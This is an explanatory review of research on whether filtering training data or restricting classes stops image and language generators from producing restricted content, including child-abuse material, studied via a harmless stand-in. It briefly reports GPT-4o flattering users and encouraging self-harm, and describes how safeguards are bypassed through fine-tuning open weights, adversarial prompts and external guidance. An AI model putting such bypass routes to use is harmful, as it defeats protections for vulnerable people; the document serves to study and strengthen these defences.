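# Does restricting training data or classes stop generative models from producing restricted content?

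## What it means to restrict a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on many examples. An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A language model continues or answers a piece of text. Developers gather much of the training material from the public web, which includes material they do not want a model to produce, such as sexual images, copyrighted characters and technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Restricted content is output that a developer wants a model to be unable to produce.

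One way to try to stop a model from producing a category of content is to leave that category out of its training. In data filtering, the developer removes examples of the category from the data before training. In class restriction, the developer trains the model only on an approved list of categories, or lets users request only categories on that list. Both methods rely on the intuition that a model cannot produce what it was never trained on. How far this holds depends partly on how the models work.

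### How an image model turns noise into a picture

Most leading image generators are diffusion models, which Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative AI, calls the driving force behind today's best systems. Their training starts by spoiling pictures. As *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains, the procedure adds a little random noise to a clean image at each of many steps, until almost nothing but noise remains. If x₀ is the clean picture and ε the noise, the spoiled picture at step t is

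x_t = a_t · x₀ + b_t · ε

where a_t shrinks towards zero and b_t grows as the steps go on. A neural network receives the spoiled picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so as to reduce the squared error of that estimate, averaged over the whole training set. Data filtering acts on this average, because a picture that the developer has removed contributes nothing to it.

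To generate an image, a diffusion model starts with pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts part of it and passes the result to the next step. Rough shapes emerge first and fine detail later. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats this progression as the main difference from older generators, which went from noise to image in a single step. The image model described in *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) takes 20 steps by default and four in a faster version. Each step works on an unfinished image, so anyone who controls the process can steer the image in ways the prompt did not specify.

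A complete image generator has three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The denoising network carries out the steps just described, usually on a compressed version of the image. The image decoder, half of a component called an autoencoder, expands the result into a full-size picture. Training all three is expensive, and the standard practice is to train only the denoising network from scratch, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). Developers use an existing text encoder and autoencoder and keep their weights frozen. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, is a common choice of text encoder. Developers can also use such scores to steer a generator from outside.

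Filtering the training data may affect only part of a model, as it did with Microsoft's image model Lens. Microsoft took the text encoder from GPT-OSS, a language model by OpenAI, and the autoencoder from FLUX.2, another company's image model. It then trained the denoising network on about 800 million captioned images, after a classifier had removed those it judged "not safe for work". The filter didn't apply to the data that the other companies had already used to train the text encoder and autoencoder.

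The captions in the Lens training set were only in English, but the finished model also follows prompts in Chinese and French because GPT-OSS already represented those languages. This example is harmless, but other abilities missing from the image data can also come in through a component that somebody else trained.

Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, call the separately trained text encoder the predominant design. They estimate that the language training behind current image systems used between one trillion and a hundred trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and find that it accounts for over 80 per cent of the total computation in representative systems. They trained every component of their own model family, Halcyon, from scratch on about 100 million pairs of images and captions. Halcyon predicts an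 image piece by piece, as a language model predicts text, instead of using denoising. A version with 1.6 billion weights scored better on image quality than a conventional model that took 275 times as much computation to build. The comparison used small images, 256 pixels on a side, so it does not settle what a commercial product would need, but it does suggest that a developer could control everything an image model learns from without an obvious loss of quality.

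### How a language model learns from text

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a stretch of text. Training adjusts the model's weights according to how much probability the model gave to the token that followed. Over trillions of tokens, it learns grammar, facts and a good deal of technical skill.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pre-training on that data produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines it with smaller, selected sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, developers combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface and content filters, and release it. Data filtering happens in the first stage, before the base model exists. Developers apply most other safeguards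 later, to a model that has already learned the restricted material.

### Leaving content out, and blocking it afterwards

Creţu and colleagues break data filtering into four decisions: which concepts to remove, how to define them, how to detect them, and which parts of the model to train from scratch on the remaining data. Each decision can leave a gap. A definition that covers photographs may miss drawings and sculptures. A detector leaves some examples behind if its recall, the share of a category's examples that it catches, is below 100 per cent. The filter also does not cover reused components, as with Lens.

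The choice of concept is the least obvious of the four. Some restricted content is a composite concept, made of parts that a model can learn separately. Creţu and colleagues use "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in. To prevent that image, a developer could remove only the pictures that show the combination, or remove every picture of a child, which is a far larger intervention. Both are called data filtering, and Creţu and colleagues note that the term has no agreed definition in policy documents or research papers, so two developers who report that they "filtered the training data" may have done very different things.

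Class restriction is easiest to see in laboratory work, where every image is labeled and researchers know exactly what each model trained on. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet, a standard research collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It treats 131 dog-related classes as allowed and the other 869, including garbage trucks, as forbidden. The forbidden classes stand in for content such as weapons or adult material. The paper calls a model trained only on the allowed classes the "safe model" and uses it as the safety baseline for its own, more elaborate method. Training a model on everything and then offering users only approved categories is a weaker restriction, because the weights may still hold the rest.

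Safeguards added later start from a model that is already trained. Refusal training, part of post-training, rewards a language model for declining certain requests. Concept removal, called unlearning in language models and concept erasure in image models, alters the trained weights to suppress a particular subject. Filters are separate programs that check prompts and outputs. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) lists further techniques for image models, including methods that steer denoising away from unsafe pictures and a version of CLIP altered for safety. It describes the whole group as reactive.

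Each of these methods has some use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. It expresses less confidence in unlearning, which can fail under pressure and can damage unrelated abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) go further, arguing that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. They argue that cleverly written prompts get around refusal training, brief further training reverses unlearning, and easily found attacks defeat even the classifiers that guard commercial services. They therefore recommend acting on the training data.

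### Why developers of open-weight models care most

The force of that argument depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through a website or a programming interface.

A closed-weight developer can therefore keep filters in place, watch for misuse, bar customers and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it cannot remove copies from other people's machines. That model had over three million downloads a month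 when the paper was written.

Users who hold the weights can also switch off any filter that runs beside the model, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. Safeguards inside the weights take more work to remove, but people do it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* likewise found numerous open-weight models altered to perform harmful tasks.

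Filtering the data looks attractive because it leaves no safeguard to turn off and no suppressed ability to uncover. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. The evidence for text is encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering before training made language models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added afterwards. It also recommends filtering for closed-weight models, because classifiers on prompts will not stop every attack.

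### The claim under test, and who relies on it

The claim behind restricting training data is that a model cannot produce what it never saw. Creţu and colleagues report that earlier research described data filtering as the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI laboratories use at least basic filtering as part of their safety work.

The most public commitment concerns child safety. In April 2024, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, announced the Safety by Design principles. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists the original signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July 2024. According to Thorn (2024), signatories commit to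 avoiding or mitigating training data with a known risk of containing child sexual abuse material, detecting and removing such material, and reporting confirmed cases to the authorities. They also commit to addressing the risk that arises when a training set contains depictions of children alongside adult sexual content.

Thorn justifies this last undertaking by pointing to compositional generalization, in which a model combines parts that occurred in training into a combination that did not. The undertaking matters for the claim because it implies that removing the illegal images does not guarantee safety, and that developers should also keep the ingredients apart. The principles do not specify how far apart, and Meta (2024) adopted them "to be applied as appropriate", which leaves room for discretion.

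Eighteen months later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that leading companies had filtered multiple training datasets for abusive material. It concluded that this "isn't enough", and that more companies needed measures to prevent models from combining concepts. The report relied partly on figures from the companies themselves, which Thorn did not verify. When the companies made their pledges, nobody had assessed whether removing images of children from training data achieves its purpose, which is why Creţu and colleagues undertook their study.

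The claim that a model cannot produce what it never saw is ambiguous. "Never saw" may mean that the training data lacked the finished combination, that it lacked one of the parts, or only that a filter found nothing. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through them. Checking each document's main language would have missed those phrases. "Cannot" is also ambiguous, since a developer may be satisfied if production becomes slow and difficult rather than impossible. Creţu and colleagues measure success by the effort an adversary needs.

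### Three situations

The effort needed to produce restricted content depends on what a person can do to the model, and the evidence covers three situations. The first is direct prompting, which uses the model as released, with no change to its weights and no second model. In the second, an outside signal supplies what the training left out. For an image model, this is usually external guidance, in which a separate model steers the generator during sampling. *GUIDE* (2024), which studies how models can learn new classes without forgetting old ones, includes a small demonstration in which an outside classifier steers a diffusion model trained only on goldfish and tiger sharks towards classes it had never trained on. For a language model, the signal can be a document placed in the prompt. The third situation is fine-tuning, which adds the missing material to the weights themselves.

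| Situation | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Yes, subject to the developer's filters and monitoring | Yes, with external filters easily disabled |
| Guidance by a second model | Not normally, because the service does not expose the sampling steps | Yes |
| A document in the prompt | Yes, where the service accepts one | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Only where the developer offers it | Yes |

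Models with closed weights can sometimes still be fine-tuned. Creţu and colleagues point out that OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o as a service, in which customers supply the examples and OpenAI runs the training. They also describe web services that adapt image models to a particular person without requiring customers to write code. A user of an open-weight model may therefore not need the equipment or skill to alter it if someone else will do the work.

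## Why a model can produce what it was never shown

The claim that a model cannot produce what it was never trained on combines three statements: that the training set contains no examples of the restricted content, that the model is unable to produce that content, and that the content does not appear when people use the model. Some of these can be true while others are false. Data filtering changes the examples, but developers mostly care about the outputs. The outputs depend on the model's abilities, which nobody can determine directly from the data.

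*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing examples of some content from the training data does not guarantee that a model won't produce that content. The paper is about unlearning, where researchers treat retraining from scratch without the unwanted data as the ideal, which amounts to data filtering. It argues that a developer can delete only individual items, such as particular pictures of Spiderman, while the model also learns patterns spread across many other items. Photographs of people in Halloween costumes may be enough for a model to generate a recognizable Spiderman. A model trained without a certain phone number may still write it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A high-school chemistry course contains enough information, in principle, to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

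These are arguments more than tests, and some are weaker than others. A program that writes ten random digits will produce any given phone number about once in ten billion attempts, but that hardly counts as an ability. The only example that uses a real model is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It draws a passable Mickey Mouse, but its training data included people's own photographs of the character. The case therefore shows that filtering by license can leave examples of a concept in the training data. It doesn't show what a model can produce without any examples, which researchers can test only with a training set whose entire contents they know.

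### The blue circle

Suppose a developer trains an image model on red circles, red squares and blue squares, each labeled with its color and shape, and then asks for a blue circle. The model will produce one if it has learned that one part of the label sets the color and the other sets the shape. Combining learned parts in new ways like this is called compositional generalization. A model that has only stored the three kinds of picture will fail. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, so the developer can't tell from a low training error which one the model has learned.

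Red squares and blue squares differ only in color, and red squares and red circles differ only in shape, so the training data separates the two attributes. If the data contained only red circles and blue squares, color and shape would always change together, and nothing would indicate which part of the label controlled color and which controlled shape.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, ran an experiment of this kind with three attributes: shape, color and size. They generated the pictures themselves, so they knew which combinations were missing. Their diffusion model trained on four of the eight combinations and learned those first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to produce combinations that differed from a training example in one attribute. Around the 40th, it produced small blue triangles when prompted, although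 these differed from every training example in at least two attributes.

The small blue triangles appeared abruptly, and Okawa and colleagues offer a simple explanation. If a combination needs n separate abilities, and the model has a chance p of acquiring each one at every training step, then the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If the chance p of learning an ability at each step is 0.05, then after 20 steps a model has a 64 per cent chance of having any one ability but only a 26 per cent chance of having three together. By 60 steps the gap has narrowed, with chances of 95 and 87 per cent. The formula assumes that a model learns each ability independently and never loses it, which is a strong simplification. If it is roughly right, with more training a model will learn even complicated combinations, and a test made early in training will understate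 what the finished model can do.

Okawa and colleagues also found a training set on which composition failed. The set tied small size to triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this.

### Why imperfect learning makes new pictures

It is less obvious why a diffusion model should combine anything. Its training objective, taken literally, rewards copying. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from this puzzle. For a finite training set, there is an exact formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible error. Given a spoiled picture x_t, its best estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on:

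estimate = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x_t − a_t · xᵢ‖² / 2b_t²)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that x_t began as training picture i, and a_t and b_t are the fading and noise factors from the training procedure. During denoising, the image moves towards the training picture it most resembles. This raises that picture's weight, which moves the image closer still, until only one picture is left. A model that met its objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training set, and filtering restricted content out of the data would always stop the model from producing it.

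Real models fall short of the objective, and Kamb and Ganguli trace their originality to the way they fall short. They study convolutional networks, which process each pixel using only a small window around it and treat similar windows much the same wherever they occur in the picture. Each patch of the new image therefore comes to resemble a patch from a training picture, and distant patches can resemble different pictures, so the result is a mosaic. In the simplest case, the training set consists of one all-black picture and one all-white picture. A perfect learner could produce only those two, but a learner restricted to three-by-three-pixel windows can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority color of its window, and there are an enormous number of these.

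The theory predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. On four standard collections of small images, the median r² (1 would be a perfect match) was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching network. The formula also reproduced network errors such as trousers with three legs, which occur because late in the process each part of the image develops without information about the rest. Agreement fell to 0.77 for a network with attention, a mechanism that links distant parts of an image, but this was still higher than the 0.48 for a formula for pure copying. Large commercial generators rely on attention and follow detailed text prompts, so the theory only partly explains their behavior.

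*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends the idea to models that follow several instructions at once. Bradley trained models on computer-generated scenes of one to three objects, supplied the objects' locations, and then asked for more than three objects. The models differed only in the format of the locations. A model that received a grid marking every object could place up to seven. One that received a list of coordinates never got past three, and one whose grid marked a single object stopped at two. In the successful model, each region of the image depended on nearby pixels and nearby instructions. When Bradley rebuilt the worst model to work this way, its limit rose from two objects to nine.

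This result means that two developers could filter the same dataset in the same way and get models with very different abilities, so knowing what is in the training data isn't enough to predict what a model will combine. Bradley also examined SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model. The separation between instructions was mostly absent at the level of raw pixels, but Bradley found evidence of it in the network's internal features, where concepts such as style and content can vary independently.

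What a model can produce also depends on how much data it is trained on. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that diffusion models learn the rules of an artificial grammar level by level, starting with the smallest groupings. With little data, their output is coherent locally but not as a whole. The same pattern appeared in models trained on web text and on ImageNet.

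### When composition fails, and when it only seems to

A model that has learned two concepts cannot always combine them. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) trained a standard diffusion model on three groups of pictures: rooms that were mostly empty, rooms that mostly held a couch, and rooms that mostly held one other object. They then combined the model's denoising estimates for the three groups to request both objects. When the other object was a painting, some of the generated pictures contained both, since paintings hang on walls and couches stand on floors. When it was a coffee table, which also needs floor space, the generated pictures were badly warped and never contained both, even though about 1.7 per cent of the training pictures in each group did.

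Soiffer and colleagues blame the network's poor estimates in regions where it had little training. They tested this on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer, using a method that corrects the arithmetic of combining estimates. The correction cut the error from 0.64 to 0.08 when they used exact values, but raised it from 0.85 to 2.83 when they used estimates from a model trained on 10,000 examples. They conjecture that no technique applied after training can efficiently fix such cases.

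This result offers developers little reassurance. The experiments added separate signals together, which is a different task from answering one prompt that names both objects. They also tested only plain models. Soiffer and colleagues suggest that other designs may compose better, including those that work on compressed images, as most leading generators do.

A failed request is weak evidence that a model can't produce something. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested it on small blue ones. In some of their five runs, ordinary requests succeeded after about 8,000 training steps; in others they never did. Either adjusting the model's internal signals or exaggerating the color in the request produced small blue circles in every run from about 6,000 steps onwards, but not before.

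The experiment shows that the three statements behind the original claim need not all be true together. The training data never included small blue circles, and for roughly the first 6,000 steps the model showed no sign of being able to produce them. It then gained the ability, but an ordinary user would not have seen it for a while, and in some runs would never have seen it. A test with photographs of faces gave a similar result: a model trained without women in hats did not learn to produce them on request in two million steps, although Park and colleagues could make it do so by intervening inside the network. They hypothesize that generative models in general have such hidden abilities, but most of their evidence comes from simple shapes. Still, the circle experiment shows that a developer can't conclude that a filtered model lacks an ability just because prompting doesn't reveal it.

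### What a filter must remove

When restricted content is a composite of two concepts, A and B, compositional generalization determines how much a filter has to remove. A dataset may contain pictures of A alone, B alone and both together. If the developer deletes only the pictures of both, the model has still seen each part and may be able to combine them, like the model asked for a blue circle. Creţu and colleagues conclude that the filter must remove every picture of at least one part, which also removes every picture of the two together. They filter out pictures of children, the narrower and more easily defined part of their target concept.

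Creţu and colleagues also cite a more drastic restriction, in which the developers of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, trained a version without pictures of people. The developers then could not prompt it to produce any image of a person, harmful or harmless. Removing a broad enough category of training data can evidently stop direct prompts from producing that content. But Creţu and colleagues consider a model that can't generate people far less general than any existing commercial or open one.

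The argument establishes only a minimum requirement, because part A may itself be made of parts. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who tries to remove Spiderman by removing comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue and the human figure, and so removes far more than anyone intended. A reused text encoder may also supply some of what the filter took out. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model only on images that their classifier had not flagged as unsafe, and it still produced unsafe images. They suspect the cause is the generator's ability to combine concepts.

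A filter may also leave some examples in the training data. Okawa and colleagues varied how many examples of a needed attribute the training set contained. About ten pictures were enough for the model to learn to change color, but it learned to change shape only after the number of examples passed a threshold. They infer that a filter can be imperfect if it leaves fewer examples than the model needs. This is reasonable but hard to apply, because the number needed differed between two very simple attributes in the same experiment, and a developer would have to know it in advance for the real concept. The experiment also does not show whether that number grows with the dataset. If it does not, filtering would be difficult at web scale, because a filter that let through one picture in a million would leave a thousand in a collection of a billion.

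### Measuring difficulty

Creţu and colleagues measure the effort an adversary needs by defining a game that the adversary tries to win, as cryptographers do when they define security. The adversary first chooses whether and how to alter the model, and a strategy for picking prompts and starting noise. The adversary then draws one prompt and one noise pattern, generates an image and checks whether it has the desired properties. Besides showing a particular subject, the image may have to look like a photograph, for example.

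Let r be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

The difficulty measure Q is the smallest number of attempts that raises this probability to a chosen level. For a level of 95 per cent, Q is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), rounded up, or about 3/r when r is small. For illustration, the last column below uses ten seconds as the time to make and check one image.

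| Success rate per attempt (r) | Attempts for a 95% chance (Q) | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 | About 2 minutes |
| 0.1 | 29 | About 5 minutes |
| 0.01 | 299 | About 50 minutes |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 8 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | About 3.5 days |

A persistent user can get restricted content within an hour from a model that produces it only once in 100 attempts. The filtered models that Creţu and colleagues trained offered even less protection, requiring at most 12 prompts.

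Time enters their criterion directly. Let t₁ be the time needed to alter the model and t₂ the time needed to make and check one image. A model withstands a given adversary if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t_max is a limit that the developer sets, such as 20 years. For direct prompting t₁ is zero, so a closed-weight developer has to make Q very large. At ten seconds an image, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, which means that r must be below roughly one in 21 million. An open-weight developer cannot rely on Q, because an adversary can alter the model until r is high. The aim there is to raise t₁ until altering the model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch.

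The criterion also shows why imperfect filtering can be worthwhile. Cutting r from 0.25 to 0.0001 would turn two minutes' work into days, which might deter a casual user. It would do less against a determined group, because, as Creţu and colleagues point out, such people may share computing power and be in no hurry. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, whereas a person can learn from each failure and write a better prompt.

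Creţu and colleagues explain that developers cannot currently show that no adversary can win, because theory is too immature for a proof and there are far too many possible prompts and noise patterns to try. Sampling does not solve this problem. If a tester makes 10,000 images with one prompting strategy and finds nothing, r for that strategy is below about 0.0003 with 95 per cent confidence, which corresponds to a Q of about 10,000. In general, to show that an adversary needs a certain number of attempts, the tester has to make about that many, so the 20-year standard would require tens of millions. Even then, the result would hold only for that strategy. A differently worded prompt or an altered model has its own r. Park and colleagues' circles, for example, began to appear reliably only when the form of the request changed.

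Judging whether each attempt succeeded adds uncertainty. Creţu and colleagues used human raters to decide whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and the raters did not always agree.

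## Experiments: image models trained on filtered data

The most direct test of data filtering is to train the same image model twice, once with a category of pictures and once without it, and give both versions the same prompts. Few researchers have done this, because training an image model from scratch is expensive. Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children from the training data and counted the prompts needed to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, which they used as a harmless stand-in for restricted content. Friedrich and colleagues varied the share of unsafe pictures in the training data from zero to almost a tenth and used automatic judges to estimate how much of the output was unsafe.

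### Finding the pictures to remove

A filter can remove only the images that its detector finds. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, using 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, that human annotators had labeled. Some detectors used only the caption, either matching it against a list of words or passing it to a language model. Others used only the picture, either estimating the ages of the faces in it or asking a model that accepts images a yes-or-no question. The best caption detector had a recall of 58.8 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for the best image detector, because captions often leave out part of what a picture shows.

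The highest recall, 93.9 per cent, came from a combination that flagged a picture if either an image model or a list of 556 words flagged it. The model and the list miss different pictures, so together they catch more, but the combination also has the false alarms of both. It flagged 35 per cent of the pictures that showed no child. The word list added to the false alarms by matching parts of words, so it counted "celebration" as a mention of a "brat". Another combination caught 91.7 per cent with half the false alarms.

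The filter deleted 27.2 per cent of the 2.3 million images in CC3M, although only about 7 per cent of the dataset shows a child. By those figures, roughly three out of four deleted images had no child in them.

Even a filter that misses only 6 per cent of the images of children leaves many behind in a large dataset. If a developer collected two billion images and 7 per cent of them showed children, as in CC3M, the filter would miss 8.4 million of the 140 million images of children. Checking the whole collection one image at a time would also take about ten years. Developers can divide the work among many machines, but that costs money. Creţu and colleagues needed eight high-end processors for nine days to check 34 million images.

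Whether the images a filter misses matter depends on how many examples a model needs. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated this number for early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator whose training data was public. They estimated how many training images there were for each of 1,600 celebrities, politicians and artists, and generated 1,000 new images for each. They then looked for the number of training images at which the likeness suddenly improved. This threshold was between 112 and 241 images for an artist's style, depending on the model and the group of artists, and between 234 and 527 for a face.

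Verma and colleagues made these estimates from existing models by comparing people with different numbers of pictures, rather than by training models with more or fewer pictures of the same person. Counting the pictures was also difficult. One actor appeared to have only 172 until they searched for another spelling of the name and found 12,000 more. Still, the estimates bear on whether the number of examples needed grows with the dataset, which the experiments with colored shapes left open. The newest of the three models trained on about two and a half times as many images as the others, but its thresholds were only 1.2 to 1.7 times as high, and Verma and colleagues suspect that a different text encoder caused even that increase. If a few hundred images among billions can teach a model one person's face, then 8.4 million are more than enough to teach it a general concept.

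### Prompting the filtered models

Creţu and colleagues trained models on two collections. CC3M is small and varied, with carefully cleaned captions. LAION-Face has 34.3 million images, all containing a human face, with captions taken from the web almost unchanged. The most sensitive detector for LAION-Face would have cost about $23,400 and taken far too long to run, so they used the CC3M filter on both, although it caught only 87.3 per cent of the children in LAION-Face. They estimate that filtering left 9,800 images of children in CC3M (about 0.6 per cent of the remaining images) and about 519,000 in LAION-Face (about 2 per cent).

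For each collection, the researchers trained one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same settings, starting weights and data order. They trained only the denoising network from scratch and used CLIP, already trained on other data, as the text encoder. The experiment therefore tests filtering as developers usually practice it, but it can't separate the effect of images the filter missed from the effect of CLIP's earlier training.

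Creţu and colleagues recruited 1,135 people online to rate the images. Each person rated 12 images from a single model, so that nobody could compare filtered with unfiltered output, and at least three people rated every image. They rated how confident they were, from −3 to 3, that an image showed a child wearing glasses. Any rating above zero counted as a success.

With simple prompts, the filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed nine. An automated search for better wording reduced these numbers to nine and seven. The unfiltered models needed very few attempts. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary published by Creţu's research institute, says filtering adds up to about ten prompts, which implies that the unfiltered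 models needed two or three.

By the formula for Q, the rise from three attempts to twelve means that filtering cut the success rate per prompt from at least 63 per cent to between 22 and 24 per cent. That is still far above the one in 21 million that the 20-year standard would require. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such images harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

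Filtering also changed the images that counted as successes. Raters judged the people in them to be about 15 years old on average for the filtered models, and seven or eight for the unfiltered ones. Even with the automated search, the difference was more than six years after adjusting for image style and quality. The filtered models seem to have relied on the closest material left in their training data, pictures of older teenagers and young adults. On some prompts, they were also more likely than the unfiltered models to produce drawings or doll-like figures.

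The definition of a child covered anyone under 18, and a rater needed to be only slightly confident, so many of the successes were probably borderline. A stricter definition would have given a Q larger than 12, though it is hard to say how much larger. The filter therefore probably removed more of the original concept than the figure of 12 suggests.

The stand-in may also make filtering look weaker than it is, because glasses are common, sit on a face in a predictable way, and appear on plenty of adults in the training data. Other combinations may be much harder to compose, as the failed pictures of couches with coffee tables showed. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in is simpler than the illegal content they want to prevent, and that the models might handle the two differently. Researchers can't check this directly, for legal and ethical reasons.

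The models were small, trained for about five days on four processors, and produced images only 256 pixels on a side. Creţu and colleagues argue that their results are therefore an upper limit on the difficulty of producing restricted content, because filters miss more images in larger datasets and larger models combine concepts better. As evidence, they point out that the model trained on LAION-Face, the larger dataset, needed fewer prompts than the one trained on CC3M. But LAION-Face also consists entirely of faces, and after filtering, the share of its images that showed children was more than three times as high as in CC3M. Either the number of missed images or their share could explain the difference.

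### How much the share of unsafe pictures matters

Friedrich and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the number of unsafe training images from the effect of their share of the dataset. They began with 7.94 million images that other AI models had generated. LlavaGuard, a classifier that checks images against nine categories of harm, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2 per cent. From this pool they built seven datasets that varied in size and in share of unsafe images, repeating some of the unsafe ones to reach the higher shares. They trained an identical model with 1.2 billion weights on each dataset.

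They then tested each model with 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were meant to draw out unsafe images. They used LlavaGuard to classify the results and three other classifiers as an independent check.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting repeats | Output judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
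| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| About 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but with diminishing effect. The first 1.2 per cent added four points, while the step from 5 to 9.6 per cent added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarize this with a curve often used for the effect of a drug dose:

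unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Here p is the percentage of unsafe training images. When p is 1.2, the fraction equals one half, so the curve has made half of its rise. It levels off at about 27 per cent. The curve fits the measurements well, but this is weak evidence for its shape, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the seven datasets contain only four different values of p.

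The effect appeared only with adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1 per cent unsafe images, which Friedrich and colleagues regard as the classifier's error level. Most users would therefore notice no difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model. On adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3 per cent with no unsafe training images to 29.2 per cent with the largest share. The percentages in the table come from a test made up mostly of adversarial prompts, so they are a poor guide to how often unsafe images appear in everyday use.

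The share of unsafe images in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Models trained on eight million and one million images, with the same unsafe share of 1.2 per cent, did not differ by more than chance would allow, although the larger dataset contained eight times as many unsafe images. Two other datasets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, but these made up 1.2 per cent of one and 9.6 per cent of the other, and the model trained on the second did clearly worse. The model trained on the smallest dataset, of 100,000 images, was an exception. Friedrich and colleagues attribute its higher rate to the dataset's lack of variety.

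Part of the reason is that every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, which makes 25.6 million images, counting repeats, regardless of the size of the dataset. If 1.2 per cent of the dataset is unsafe, about 310,000 of those images are unsafe. A smaller dataset contains fewer unsafe images but repeats each one more often. With a fixed amount of training, the share of unsafe images therefore also determines how often the model trains on one.

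To distinguish the two, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on data that was 0.6 per cent unsafe. In the second half of training, its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent on a reduced set of 4,000 prompts. By the end it had processed about as many unsafe images as the 1.2 per cent model did in a normal run, yet its unsafe rate was about a percentage point lower. This supports the idea that the share of unsafe images is what matters. But this was a single training run, and a one-point difference is not much larger than the sampling error.

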